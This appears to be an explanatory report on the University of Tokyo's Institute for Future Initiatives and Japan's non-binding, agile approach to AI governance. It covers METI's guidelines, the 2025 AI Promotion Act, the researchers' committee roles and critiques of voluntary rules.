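# The University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives on Japan's soft-law and agile approach to AI governance

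## What is the Institute for Future Initiatives, and what was it studying?

The Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI) is a policy research institute at the University of Tokyo. Since 2019 it has studied Japan's approach to governing artificial intelligence in working papers, policy recommendations and public events. Japan relies mainly on guidelines that carry no penalties and that ministries revise often. Existing laws on matters such as privacy and copyright also apply, and a 2025 law promotes AI rather than restricting it. Two IFI researchers, Toshiya Watanabe and Arisa Ema, sat on government committees that prepared the guidelines, Watanabe as chair.

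Legal scholars use the term "soft law" for guidelines, standards and codes that state expected conduct but that courts cannot enforce. Hard law consists of binding statutes and regulations, usually with penalties.

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024 are soft law. Nagano (2025), an official at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), said in *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向* that they are meant to encourage companies that develop, provide or use AI to take precautions voluntarily, and that they are revised once or twice a year. The Act on the Protection of Personal Information is hard law, and a 2020 amendment to it requires businesses to report data leaks to a national commission. Tomomi Hioki, a lawyer and visiting researcher at IFI, explained these duties at a symposium in early 2022, recorded in Watanabe, Ema and colleagues' *デジタルデータガバナンスシンポジウム*.

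Hioki also gave an example of the two kinds of rule working together. Under the privacy law, universities are now expected to write their own codes for handling research data. If a code is sound and the university follows it, she expected the commission would in principle not use its supervisory powers. A voluntary code can have consequences under a binding statute, which is one reason "Japan uses soft law" is too simple a description.

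### Timeline

METI's Iino (2024), in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, describes the steps that led to the 2024 guidelines. *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and METI, begins its account earlier, with a G7 meeting in 2016. The date of the law comes from KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*.

- **2016:** Japan proposes shared principles for AI development at the G7 communications ministers' meeting in Takamatsu.
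- **March 2019:** The Cabinet Office publishes the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI.
- **2021 to January 2022:** METI publishes its Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, then version 1.1.
- **May 2023:** Japan, holding the G7 presidency, launches the Hiroshima AI Process on advanced AI.
- **April 2024:** MIC and METI merge three earlier sets of guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business.
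- **May 2025:** Parliament passes the AI Promotion Act, which contains no penalties.

### The institute and its AI project

The University of Tokyo created the Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI) in April 2019 by merging the Policy Alternatives Research Institute (PARI) with IR3S, a sustainability research network. *About IFI* describes the institute's task as making policy recommendations about future society and supporting the university's work on the UN Sustainable Development Goals. AI is one part of this broad task.

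The AI work began before the Institute for Future Initiatives was founded. The Policy Alternatives Research Institute held its tenth-anniversary conference in February 2018, and later that year its staff ran public events on European data protection law and on robots, AI and human enhancement. The newer institute includes both events in the record of its AI study group. Later events covered China's AI principles (2019), AI in policing (2020), the auditing of AI services (2021) and the move from principles to practice (2023).

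These activities belong to the AI Governance Project, part of IFI's technology governance unit. The University of Tokyo's *AI Governance Project* describes it as a platform where people from different sectors and countries can discuss the ethical, legal and social issues that AI raises. The project's study groups cover topics including risk in AI services, medical AI, avatars, and "memory and forgetting". Its collaborators include the electronics company NEC, the consulting group Deloitte Tohmatsu, the Toyota Foundation and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum.

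Much of the research concerned the difficulty companies had in putting AI principles such as fairness into practice after they and governments had adopted them. At the 2022 symposium, Ema attributed part of this difficulty to the structure of Japanese industry. An AI service in Japan often passes through a long chain of firms before it reaches a consumer, whereas the large American platforms handle everything from development to operation themselves. A Japanese firm in the middle of the chain may not know whether its supplier checked for bias, or who pays when something goes wrong. Ema therefore argued for what she called a governance ecosystem, in which outside audits, insurance, whistleblowing and public bodies supplement each firm's internal controls. She saw the choice between soft and hard law as one of the design decisions within that ecosystem.

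The project's main tool for this is the risk chain model. Researchers and a company take an AI service, write out scenarios in which it could do harm, and decide for each one whether the maker of the system, the firm that provides the service, or the user is best placed to act. One service can need all three to act on different risks. By early 2022 the project had put six worked cases online for other firms to start from, and it planned about six more for the following fiscal year.

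Public research money supported part of this work. KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, lists ¥34 million for *Global Governance of the New Information Technology and Biotechnology*, a project that ran from April 2018 to March 2022. Hideaki Shiroyama, a professor at the university's graduate school of public policy, led it, and Ema was among the co-investigators. The team compared AI governance across countries and sectors, and compared AI with genome editing and other new technologies. One of its conclusions was that soft law, which the project had listed as a keyword, matters for governing these technologies. IFI published several of the resulting papers in its working paper series in 2023.

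### Researchers with government posts

Arisa Ema works in science and technology studies, which examines how research and technology develop in society. According to her own page, *Arisa EMA / 江間 有沙*, she moved from PARI to IFI in April 2019 and held her post there until October 2023. Since November 2023 she has been an associate professor at Tokyo College, another institute of the same university. Tokyo College and her entry in the University of Tokyo's staff directory, *EMA Arisa*, both confirm this post. Older university pages still give her IFI title, so it is easy to credit her recent work to the wrong institute.

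Toshiya Watanabe came to policy from engineering. He trained in inorganic materials, worked for the manufacturer TOTO from 1984, and moved to the University of Tokyo in 1998, where he turned to intellectual property and technology management. He was an IFI professor until the 2024 fiscal year, according to KAKEN's *渡部 俊也 Watanabe Toshiya*. The University of Tokyo's *Watanabe Toshiya* now describes him as a visiting professor at IFI and vice president of Science Tokyo, a separate university.

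Watanabe chaired METI's expert groups. METI's *AI 原則の実践の在り方に関する検討会 委員名簿*, the membership list of the group behind the Governance Guidelines, lists him as chair and an IFI professor in 2021. METI's *AI 原則の実践の在り方に関する検討会 令和４年度委員名簿* (2023) shows that he was still chair in March 2023. Ema is on neither list.

Watanabe and Ema both joined the next group, which METI set up in 2023 to prepare the Guidelines for Business. METI's member list for the second meeting, *第二回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン 検討会 委員名簿*, lists Watanabe, deputy director of IFI, as chair and Ema, also from IFI, as a member. Ema stayed on for a time after her move, and MIC's *ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン 検討会 委員名簿* lists her under Tokyo College. By the ninth meeting, in March 2026, she had left and Watanabe was still chair, now under his Science Tokyo title, according to *第9回 AI事業者ガイドライン 検討会 委員名簿* (2026) from IPA, the public agency that houses Japan's AI Safety Institute.

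Ema was IFI's only connection to the Cabinet Office. She belonged to the council that wrote the 2019 Social Principles, and the Cabinet Office's *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議」議長、副議長及び構成員について* (2023) still listed her as a member in April 2023, with the title of IFI associate professor. The following month the government launched its AI Strategy Council, which she also joined. *人工知能（AI）と私たちの社会* (Ema, 2025) listed both posts as current in January 2025, along with advisory work for the education ministry, the Tokyo metropolitan government and the city of Kobe.

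IFI then had a smaller formal role, and its people were much less involved in the law than in the guidelines. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ制度研究会 構成員名簿*, the member list of the study group that did the preparatory work for the AI Promotion Act, includes nobody from IFI. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会 委員名簿*, the member list of a newer panel on AI strategy, includes Ema, but as a member from Tokyo College, and nobody from IFI.

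### How much weight their analysis can bear

Watanabe and Ema heard what companies, consumer groups and officials said while the texts could still be changed. This makes their work useful, since an outside scholar usually has only the published version. But they are also less independent, because they helped to make the guidelines they assess.

An exchange at the 2022 symposium illustrates the difficulty. Watanabe, who was moderating and then chaired METI's group, asked Ema whether practice could keep up with the technology only through something like agile governance, METI's model of setting goals, acting, evaluating and revising the rules in a continuous cycle. She agreed. Because Watanabe had a stake in the answer, the exchange does not amount to two independent endorsements. Ema also worried that ordinary users might not keep pace with constant revision, in which case Japan might need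 special zones or some similar arrangement.

She was blunter about the council that drafted Japan's principles, of which she was a member. She told the symposium that the principles were good in content but that the council was not diverse enough, and she suspected that this had lowered the principles' standing abroad. She compared its make-up with that of the group behind the EU's guidelines on trustworthy AI, which came out at about the same time. Such criticism from a member deserves more weight than praise would, because a member has something to lose by making it.

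The 2023 study group had 18 members including the chair, among them people from IBM Japan, the AI company Preferred Networks and two consumer organisations. METI ran the secretariat with Boston Consulting Group. The membership list does not show who wrote the text or who wanted which sentence.

Some of the project's industry partners had people on the same committees. Takashi Matsumoto of Deloitte Tohmatsu wrote a 2020 paper with Ema on identifying risk controls for AI services, and served with her in METI's 2023 group. Miho Naganuma of NEC sat on all three Cabinet Office bodies whose lists appear above. According to AI Standards Hub's *Kit Kitamura*, one of the AI Safety Institute's principal experts is also a visiting researcher at IFI. These overlaps are public and unsurprising in a specialised field, but they make agreement among IFI, its partners and the ministries weak evidence that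 the approach works, since many of the same people were involved in all three.

### Who speaks for IFI

Policy recommendations that IFI publishes as an institute count as institutional positions. The few on AI deal with particular instruments, such as AI audits (October 2023) and the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, and do not amount to a general position on soft law.

A paper by an IFI researcher expresses its author's view. *AI ガバナンスの課題と展望* (Ema, 2023), IFI Working Paper No. 19, presents Ema's own arguments about turning principles into practice and dividing work between people and machines. Since November 2023, she has written as a Tokyo College scholar, except where IFI published her work as a recommendation.

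Guests at events that IFI co-organised, including Fumiko Kudo, Toshiya Jitsuzumi, Kyoko Yoshinaga and Hiroki Habuka, speak for themselves and not for IFI. This is easy to miss because they belong to a small circle of people who often work together. Kudo is at Osaka University, in a research centre that collaborates with IFI's AI project, and in 2025 she shared a Rakuten technology award with Ema and Jitsuzumi, a professor at Chuo University. Yoshinaga is at Keio University. Habuka is at Kyoto University, and before that he was the METI official in charge of international coordination on governance strategy, in the secretariat of the group that Watanabe chaired in 2021.

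They also have ties to government. Kudo was a member of the Cabinet Office study group that preceded the 2025 law. Yoshinaga has been on the Guidelines for Business group since 2023, and Habuka joined its working group after he left METI. Jitsuzumi, like Shiroyama, belongs to the communications ministry's conference on AI and society, according to the ministry's *AI ネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2025). Their views can corroborate those of IFI researchers on points of fact, but they are not an outside check on the work of Watanabe and Ema.

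A University of Tokyo affiliation does not by itself show that someone belongs to the Institute for Future Initiatives. Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the Cabinet Office study group, belongs to the engineering school. Hiromi Yokoyama, who co-authored a 2026 review of why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it, works at the university's Kavli Institute for the Physics and Mathematics of the Universe.

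## How does agile governance work, and why did IFI researchers support non-binding rules?

METI developed agile governance, its model of continuous revision, in three Governance Innovation reports. In 2020 it argued that law should state goals and give companies more say in how to reach them. In 2021 it added a cycle of steps, and in January 2022 it combined these two ideas and also addressed incentives.

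The model originated outside IFI, in reports by a study group chaired by Noriyuki Yanagawa, an economist at the University of Tokyo. By 2022 only one member of the group held an IFI post, the visiting professor Keita Nishiyama. Watanabe then chaired the group that applied the model to AI, and Ema took it up in her own writing.

METI's (2022) case for agile governance begins with the weaknesses of ordinary regulation. Detailed rules for one type of business soon go out of date, connected systems make it hard to tell who caused an accident, and digital services cross the boundaries of countries and ministries. Companies also know far more about their systems than officials do. At a February 2022 session, Yanagawa concluded that the private sector should take the lead in writing guidelines because it has the information that legislators lack, according to the Japan Deep Learning Association's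 (JDLA) *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #6* (2022).

METI did not expect markets alone to regulate companies' behavior, because users can rarely judge how a service handles their data and a dominant platform may leave them no real choice.

### The cycle

Every organisation that governs something, whether a company, a ministry or a non-profit group, goes through the same steps:

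1. Study the conditions and risks around the technology, including whom it affects.
2. Set goals and decide how to balance them where they conflict, for example when a better service needs more personal data.
3. Design a system to reach the goals. It includes technology, organisations and rules, from a company's terms of service to statutes.
4. Run and monitor the system, tell the people it affects about its risks and results, and give anyone it harms a route to redress.
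5. Evaluate whether the system meets the goals. If it does not, return to step 3.
6. Check whether conditions or risks have changed. If they have, return to step 2 and reconsider the goals.

Steps 3 to 5 form an inner loop, which METI compares to the "plan, do, check, act" routine of ordinary quality management. The model adds an outer loop, in which the goals themselves can be revised.

Ema's slides on AI governance, for example, list 16 risk scenarios for a hiring tool, including a change in the kind of staff that employers want. The maker watches for shifts in the data, the service provider checks accuracy and retrains the model, and the employer tracks its own changing needs. These tasks all belong to the inner loop. But if the public came to reject automated screening altogether, retraining would not help, and the company would have to reconsider why it uses the tool.

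Some loops repeat more often than others. METI expected a drone delivery service to revise its arrangements often, while the values in the constitution would change only through long public deliberation.

### What METI left to law

METI's reports give companies the central role but keep a good deal of law. METI suggested one arrangement in which a statute sets the level of protection, companies choose how to reach it, and customers and the public judge the results. Outside certifiers can check companies against standards, so that business partners need not investigate one another. METI accepted that statutes might set even the detailed rules for systems such as nuclear power stations, where an accident could be catastrophic.

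Sandboxes deal with products that rule-makers did not foresee. A company applies to run a trial, the responsible regulator approves it, and officials use the trial data to reconsider the existing rule. A separate procedure lets a company ask in advance whether a regulation applies to its plans.

The inspection rule for industrial gas plants is an example of a more flexible binding rule. Plants must normally shut down once a year for a safety inspection. Since 2017, operators with real-time sensor data and advanced risk management have been allowed to run their plants for up to eight years without stopping, but they must still carry out the inspections.

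METI also suggested strict criminal liability for companies involved in accidents, meaning that prosecutors would not have to prove fault. Prosecutors would defer prosecution if the company shared what it knew and compensated the victims of a foreseeable risk. After an unforeseeable accident, the company would have to help investigators and promise improvements. A company that refused would face a heavy financial penalty and could lose its certification.

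Agile governance therefore differs from soft law. METI designed it to give companies wide freedom, with serious consequences if they misuse it. Japan's AI guidelines adopted the agile governance cycle without those consequences.

### The 2021 finding

Watanabe's expert group considered whether AI needed a binding law of its own. In METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (July 2021), the group called binding requirements across all sectors "unnecessary at the moment". Its immediate grounds were the opinions of industry and a plan to improve consumers' understanding of AI with the help of a government handbook.

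The group also relied on METI's general argument that law struggles to keep pace with AI and that detailed rules can hinder innovation. Hiroki Habuka, who led the drafting of the 2022 report, later wrote in *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that this was the reason for the finding. The group added that the same technology can carry very different risks. For example, people can easily refuse to use face recognition to unlock a phone, but they cannot easily refuse it when cameras track crowds across a city. For cars and health care, the group preferred to leave the rules to existing regulators.

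The evidence from industry supports a narrower conclusion than the group drew. Much of it came from comments that companies and trade associations sent to the European Commission in 2020. Many of them accepted rules for high-risk AI in principle, provided the scope was clear, and comments on rules for remote biometric identification were generally favourable. None of them supported binding regulation of every AI application. Their comments are therefore a good argument against a law covering all AI, but a much weaker one against a law covering dangerous uses.

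The group conceded that consumers' AI literacy would help only if companies supplied information about AI, which was one of its reasons for wanting guidelines. In a European survey it cited, 43% of consumers felt they did not receive enough of this information.

The group acknowledged that companies might have too little incentive to use guidelines, so it suggested extra points in government procurement for firms that respected AI principles. It proposed to monitor use of the guidelines only loosely, for example by survey. It also did not settle how victims would be compensated when nobody could show whose negligence had caused the harm. Japan's Product Liability Act does not solve this problem because, as Habuka pointed out, it covers physical objects and so may apply to a machine but not to the AI program inside it.

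IFI directly influenced one passage, in which the group cited the 2020 paper by Ema and Takashi Matsumoto on dividing responsibility along a supply chain to explain why Japanese companies need a shared understanding of risk. METI and Ema are therefore partly relying on the same work when they agree on this point.

### The Governance Guidelines

To help companies apply broad principles in their daily work, the group produced METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.1* (2022), which follow the six steps of the agile cycle. The guidelines contain 14 main "action targets" and seven subsidiary ones, which METI considers suitable for every company whose AI could do more than minor harm. Hypothetical examples show how firms of different sizes might meet each target, and companies are free to ignore or adapt these examples.

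The central target is gap analysis. A company compares an AI system with the goals it has set, such as fairness or privacy, assesses what harm any shortfall could cause, and decides whether that harm is acceptable given its severity, scope and frequency. If it is not, the company reconsiders the system, whether it is still being designed or already in use. People outside the project should take part. METI added that finding a gap is not in itself a reason to stop developing or selling the system.

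An appendix turns this into questions for developers. On fairness, for example, they ask whether similar systems have caused incidents, whether people already face discrimination where the system will be used, and which measure of fairness suits the case. On maintenance, they ask whether they could restore an earlier model if the new one failed.

In one example, a developer discovers late in a project that its customer's planned use is risky. It has to pay part of the redesign cost, and from then on it shares its gap analysis with customers at the start of a project. In another, a large company requires an ethics committee to review every project, while a small one relies on its chief technology officer and a meeting that includes staff from outside development.

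Under several targets, a company is expected either to act or to be ready to explain why it has not, which gives it a lot of discretion. One of METI's examples is a firm that sells AI to other businesses and sees no need to hear from consumers or ethics experts. An enforceable rule would probably have to specify whether that was acceptable.

METI called the guidelines a "living document", but it also saw a danger in constant revision. Another of its hypothetical companies tries to avoid "governance fatigue" by reviewing risks at regular intervals instead of reacting to every development. The government merged these guidelines into the Guidelines for Business in 2024.

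### Ema's argument

In Working Paper No. 19 (March 2023), Ema described a clash between two engineering cultures. Software developers treat their products as a "permanent beta", a test version that never becomes final. They release early, accept some faults and correct them through updates. AI strengthens this habit because new data often improves predictions. When COVID-19 changed how people travelled and shopped, for instance, models trained on earlier behaviour became much less useful.

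Medicine and transport have a safety culture, in which even small faults may be unacceptable. Drug developers run repeated trials before selling a drug, and self-driving cars spent years in restricted areas before reaching public roads. Ema considers this caution especially strong in Japan and connects it with the complaint that Japanese manufacturers lose in business despite having better technology.

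She points out that constant updating has its own technical risks. Developers may have no time to check new data, a burst of one-sided data can distort a model, and a model can fit its training data so closely that it fails on new data.

She also argues that legislation tends to lag behind AI because it takes a long time. But changing laws and standards as fast as software would be unrealistic, because everyone would have to keep adapting. She therefore calls non-binding frameworks and tools "one answer" to rapid change.

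This is a modest claim, and its second half is a problem for guidelines too, because a company that takes a guideline seriously has to keep up with each new version. The advantage of a non-binding text is that a company that falls behind has not broken the law.

### Safety-critical uses

Slow legislation is a good reason to want rules that officials can revise quickly, but it does not show that those rules should be non-binding. A statute can set a goal and leave the technical details to regulations or standards, as METI proposed. Binding rules can also change faster than the argument implies. Japan legalised conditionally automated driving on public roads in 2020, and a more advanced level from April 2023.

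The case for guidelines is strongest where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. If a shopping site recommends the wrong shoes, the company can fix the fault in the next version. When software misreads a medical scan or fails to detect a pedestrian, a later fix doesn't help the person already hurt, who probably never agreed to take part in an experiment. For these uses, the evaluation step of the agile cycle cannot replace approval beforehand.

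Supporters of agile governance largely accept this. METI made its exception for nuclear power and deferred to existing regulation of cars and health care. At the JDLA session, participants said that technologies that can affect human life, such as self-driving vehicles, need thorough rules before anyone uses them. Ema noted that people trust some technologies because their makers are cautious, and that in Japanese medicine a 2018 health ministry notice leaves the final decision to the doctor.

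Safety-critical AI still needs the agile model's continuous monitoring. Approval before sale works best for a product that stays the same, and a system that continues to learn may behave differently a year later. It is sensible to require binding approval first, then monitor the system continuously and review it again after significant changes. Ema's paper is compatible with this approach, although she does not say which rules should be binding.

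### Four problems with voluntary tools

Ema supported non-binding tools but warned of the problems that arise when there are many of them. By early 2023 Canada had published an impact assessment, Singapore a testing kit, and Japanese bodies their own guides to quality and governance. A company could not easily tell which to follow, and some tools duplicated checks that its industry already required.

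Long supply chains make the problem worse because each business customer can choose a different tool. An imaginary 20-person firm sells one model for screening job applications. Its first customer, a bank, wants a gap analysis based on METI's guidelines and an explanation of every rejection. The second, a retailer, has its own AI policy and wants figures comparing results for men and women. The third belongs to a foreign group and requires results from the group's standard test.

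Suppose each checklist takes the supplier 40 hours, including 25 on the same facts about data, accuracy and security. Answering all three takes 120 hours. If the customers accepted one common set of answers, the supplier would need 25 hours for the shared part and 15 for each customer's extra questions, or 70 in total. With a new version of the model every three months, that would save 200 hours a year.

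Ema proposes making the rules interoperable, so that work done for one set also counts under another. This would save the supplier those hours but would not remove real disagreements between customers. According to METI's guidelines, making a model easier to explain may make it less accurate. If the bank wants the clearest explanations and the retailer wants the most accurate predictions, the supplier may have to maintain two models.

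None of the three checklists is law, but the supplier loses a sale if it refuses one. In 2021, some companies warned Watanabe's group that even a list marked non-binding would become an obligation in practice.

The third concern is the burden on start-ups. Internal auditors, bias checks and a contact point for complaints cost a large company relatively little, but they can occupy much of a small company's staff. Ema warned that AI principles could become a barrier to entry if governments bought only from firms with such arrangements. METI's idea of awarding procurement points for good conduct would therefore have to account for company size, or the points would go mainly to large companies.

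The last problem is evasion. If calling a product "AI" leads to longer inspections, a company may describe it as a slightly improved version of something older. Others may ignore the principles and undercut careful competitors on price. Companies would also be tempted to relabel products under binding law, and the temptation might be greater, but a regulator with investigative powers would be more likely to catch them.

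### How Ema gathered her evidence

The paper draws on work that IFI's AI Governance Project did for its recommendations to the 2023 G7 summit. The team interviewed nearly 40 experts from business, government and universities in Japan and abroad. On 6 and 7 March 2023 it held a workshop with about 30 people, including officials, lawyers, representatives of start-ups and large companies, and guests from the OECD's AI policy network and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. Many of the Japanese participants had already given interviews, so the workshop was not an independent check on the interviews.

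The interviewees were well placed, and their accounts make the four problems credible but do not show how common they are. Ema does not say how many interviewees raised each problem or estimate the cost to companies, and the project did not compare firms under voluntary rules with firms under binding ones.

Ema says the participants reached agreement by adding the words "as far as possible" in two places after they had settled the main content of the recommendations. She explains that nobody can impose one set of values on every country or organisation, even though AI services that cross borders need compatible rules.

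### Criticism of agile governance

One of the more serious objections came from Yanagawa himself, who said at the JDLA session that if government relies on what companies know, a single company's rules could become law and help it gain a monopoly. Participants suggested keeping special interests out of the drafting and using small trials to test whether a rule benefits one firm or everyone. Trials can expose a bad rule, but someone independent still has to decide what to measure.

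Two scholars outside IFI discussed the model at a conference in August 2026. Totaro, in *Agile Governance and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to Japan's limited use of enforceable obligations and continuing problems of accountability and legal certainty. Oberlaender, in *Japan's Developing Agile Governance*, examined four METI reports from 2019 to 2025 and found unresolved trade-offs between legal certainty, adaptability and harmony with other countries' rules. He also argued that the reports both described a gradual approach to regulation and helped make it seem legitimate.

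METI is not known to have replied to either scholar, but its 2022 report suggests a partial answer. On accountability, METI could point to disclosure, routes to redress and the proposed liability for accidents. Only the liability would have real force, and the AI Promotion Act did not introduce it.

Supporters of non-binding rules could answer concerns about legal certainty by pointing to the procedure for asking in advance whether a regulation applies. That procedure helps a company with an existing regulation, but the company can't use it to find out whether following a guideline will protect it in court after an accident. METI warned in the Governance Guidelines that following them does not necessarily mean a company has complied with the law.

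## How do the 2024 guidelines and the 2025 law work without penalties?

A company that ignores the Guidelines for Business or the AI Promotion Act faces no fine, but it may damage its reputation, lose government contracts or find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident. If many companies ignored them, parliament might pass a stricter law. The strength of these pressures is much harder to establish than the contents of the two texts.

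### The Guidelines for Business

The April 2024 guidelines merged three earlier sets: MIC's guidelines on developing AI (2017), its guidelines on using AI (2019) and METI's Governance Guidelines (2022). The two ministries took public comments on the draft from 20 January to 19 February 2024, according to their overview of version 1.0.

Companies fall into three roles. Developers build and train AI models, providers turn them into systems and services, and business users apply these in their own work. All three share principles such as safety and fairness, but *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (MIC and METI, 2026) lists different tasks for each. On fairness, developers should look for bias in the training data and the model's algorithm, providers in the configuration of the system and its data, and business users in the data and prompts they enter. How much a company should do depends on how serious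 and likely the harm is, as Nagano explained.

A firm that trains an existing model further and sells a service built on the result is both a developer and a provider. If it only connects its service to another company's model, it acts as a provider. This matters in the long supply chains that Ema described.

The ministries updated the guidelines in November 2024 and March 2025 (Yoshinaga, *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, 2025). Version 1.2 is dated 31 March 2026 (MIC and METI, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要*, 2026).

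Version 1.2 deals mainly with AI agents, which pursue a goal by acting on their own, and with "physical AI", such as robots that sense their surroundings and move. The changes that the ministries presented on 12 March 2026 include these:

- **Developers** should limit the data an agent handles and check that nobody has tampered with a model they build on. They should also know that when a language model explains its decision, it produces a plausible reason and not an account of its internal logic.
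- **Providers** should give an agent only the permissions it needs, restrict the outside tools it can reach, and build in points where a person decides.
- **Business users** should check regularly what an agent has done, and should leave the decision to a person where the output could cause serious harm. They should also keep enough expertise in-house to maintain code that AI has written.

The ministries also added the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses as reference material for companies ranking their own risks. Japanese companies can use the list without taking on the duties the Act imposes.

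Each revision has made the guidelines longer, which is a problem for the small firms and local governments that are new to them. METI prepared a beginners' guide, and MIC prepared a chatbot that helps readers find the relevant passage. The consulting firm PwC, which MIC's *令和７年度の活動について* (2026) lists as a contractor to both ministries, helps the expert groups that approve the revisions.

### What companies wanted from guidelines

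IFI and Tokyo College held an event for companies and officials on 28 March 2024, three weeks before the guidelines came out. Eleven speakers, including people from METI, the city of Kobe, Toyota, Microsoft Japan, NEC and the chatbot company rinna, had one minute each. IFI's *A Networking Event to Share AI Governance Practices and Challenges Event Report* lists the themes of their talks and describes the discussions in more detail.

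Participants worried that several sets of AI rules would apply in Japan at once, and that some sectors would have much more detailed rules than others. They suggested that bodies with expertise in a sector should write its rules, and that industry should take part. The report does not name who held these views, so the views are not IFI positions.

Some participants said companies that use AI but do not build it mainly want an assurance that "as long as we do this, we will be fine". Others doubted that this was a healthy attitude. The guidelines cannot give this assurance because they leave each company to judge its own risks, though a binding rule with a clear threshold could come closer.

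Outside audits could partly substitute for penalties, because a company could show customers that someone independent had checked its work. IFI published a policy recommendation on audits, *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, in October 2023. At the March event, Akiko Murakami, head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, said she wanted to consider a system for approving private bodies that certify AI. Such a system would make it easier for customers to tell a serious audit from a superficial one.

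The event also gave an early sign of the law. Shoji Watanabe, a Cabinet Office director-general, described what the EU and the United States were doing and asked whether Japan should do nothing. Some thought the government was moving too fast, and he replied that the ruling party had already written that it would consider legislation.

### The AI Promotion Act

Parliament passed the act on 28 May 2025, and all of it was in force by 1 September. According to the law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026) in *日本の AI 法制*, only Article 7 of the act's 28 articles sets duties for businesses. The article covers companies that develop or provide AI and those that only use it at work.

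Under Article 7, businesses should endeavour to use AI actively, to become more efficient and create new industries, and must cooperate with national and local government measures. The article contains no separate duty to use AI safely.

Accounts differ on how binding the duty to cooperate is. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes it as an obligation to "endeavor to cooperate", and the government explained it to parliament in similar terms. Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University who chairs MIC's AI governance group, pointed out that the law's wording is stronger for businesses, which must cooperate, than for citizens and research bodies, which must endeavour to cooperate. He called this a clearly heavier responsibility, according to MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026), the minutes of a meeting on 12 March 2026.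 The difference is small in practice for now, since neither version carries a penalty.

The government's main tool is Article 16, which requires it to collect information about AI, analyse cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights, and then give companies guidance or advice or take other necessary measures. Press reports suggested that officials might publish the names of companies in serious cases. Parliamentary committees asked the government to protect trade secrets and avoid burdening companies with heavy demands for information.

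Suppose a recruitment company's AI tool systematically rejects older applicants. Officials could ask the company how the tool works, analyse the harm and advise a change, and the company would have a legal duty to cooperate. If it refused, they could not fine it under the 2025 law, but they could still use another law if the company had broken one. CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* notes that penalties under privacy, copyright and safety law continue to apply.

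The act also created the AI Strategy Headquarters. The prime minister heads it and every cabinet minister belongs to it, which should help with problems that involve several ministries. The act requires the government to adopt a Basic Plan for AI and write guidelines that follow the spirit of international norms.

### What followed the act

The Headquarters adopted the guidelines on 19 December 2025. They are separate from the Guidelines for Business, and more general. According to One Asia Lawyers, businesses should, under the guidelines, involve senior managers in overseeing AI and prepare for system failures. They should also explain within reason where training data came from, and work on watermarks or other ways to identify AI output. Companies whose AI has a large social influence should seek ways to share profits with the owners of the data. The guidelines are not binding and set no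 uniform standard, and each organisation decides what suits its role and uses of AI.

The Cabinet approved the first Basic Plan four days later and replaced it within seven months. The Cabinet Office's provisional translation, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), is dated 14 July 2026, and MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) reported the Cabinet's approval the same day. The government revised the plan so soon because AI was advancing rapidly, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026). The draft highlighted cyberattacks that exploit AI, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind.

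The second plan commits the government to continuously reviewing its AI rules, including the act itself, and to using its Article 16 powers more quickly. The government intends to revise the plan every year for now. The Cabinet Office's outline of the draft calls this approach "responsible agile governance". It extends METI's cycle of revision from guidelines to a statute.

Fast revision left less time for consultation. In *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見*, the Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, complained that it had less than a week to comment on the draft plan. It asked for about a month, the time the ministries had allowed for the Guidelines for Business in 2024. The group said it had made the same complaint about the December 2025 guidelines. This is a serious weakness for soft law, because companies have more reason to follow voluntary rules they helped write.

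### Kudo's argument about serious incidents

At a webinar in December 2024, Fumiko Kudo, then a member of the Cabinet Office study group, said that Japan's existing laws could deal with many of the risks of AI and that a comprehensive law might not be appropriate. She made an exception for serious incidents involving advanced or general-purpose AI models. She said in Tokyo College's *Dealing with the Brussels Effect* that arrangements for companies and authorities to share information about such incidents were insufficient, and that any new system should be based on law.

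The act only partly met her request. It gives the government a legal basis for investigating harmful cases and sharing what it learns, but it does not require companies to report incidents. For example, a developer might discover that a customer used its model to plan a cyberattack. If the developer has leaked no personal data, its duty to report leaks under the privacy law does not apply, and the AI Promotion Act does not require a report either. Officials may therefore never hear of a case they could investigate.

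Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, divide a reporting duty into four parts: who receives the report, which events trigger it, how soon it is due, and what happens if nobody sends it. They argue that nobody can enforce the duty in practice if any part is missing. Both Japanese reporting provisions they found come from the government's rules for buying and using generative AI, and apply to public bodies and their suppliers. The study found no binding duty in force outside the EU, in Japan or elsewhere, that requires providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

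### Do companies comply?

Yoshinaga, who sits on METI's expert group for the 2024 guidelines, argues that they work without penalties because Japanese companies tend to follow a ministry's guidelines. Ignoring them could harm a company's reputation, lose it government support or lead to stricter regulation. In her view, companies fear losing public trust far more than legal penalties. Leading firms also sit on the committees that write the guidelines, which implicitly commits them to the result. She adds that many technology companies were already following the three earlier sets of guidelines.

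This account is plausible for large, well-known companies that deal with ministries regularly. It explains less about small start-ups unknown to officials, or about foreign developers with little business in Japan. Yoshinaga gives reasons for her account but no figures on what companies do.

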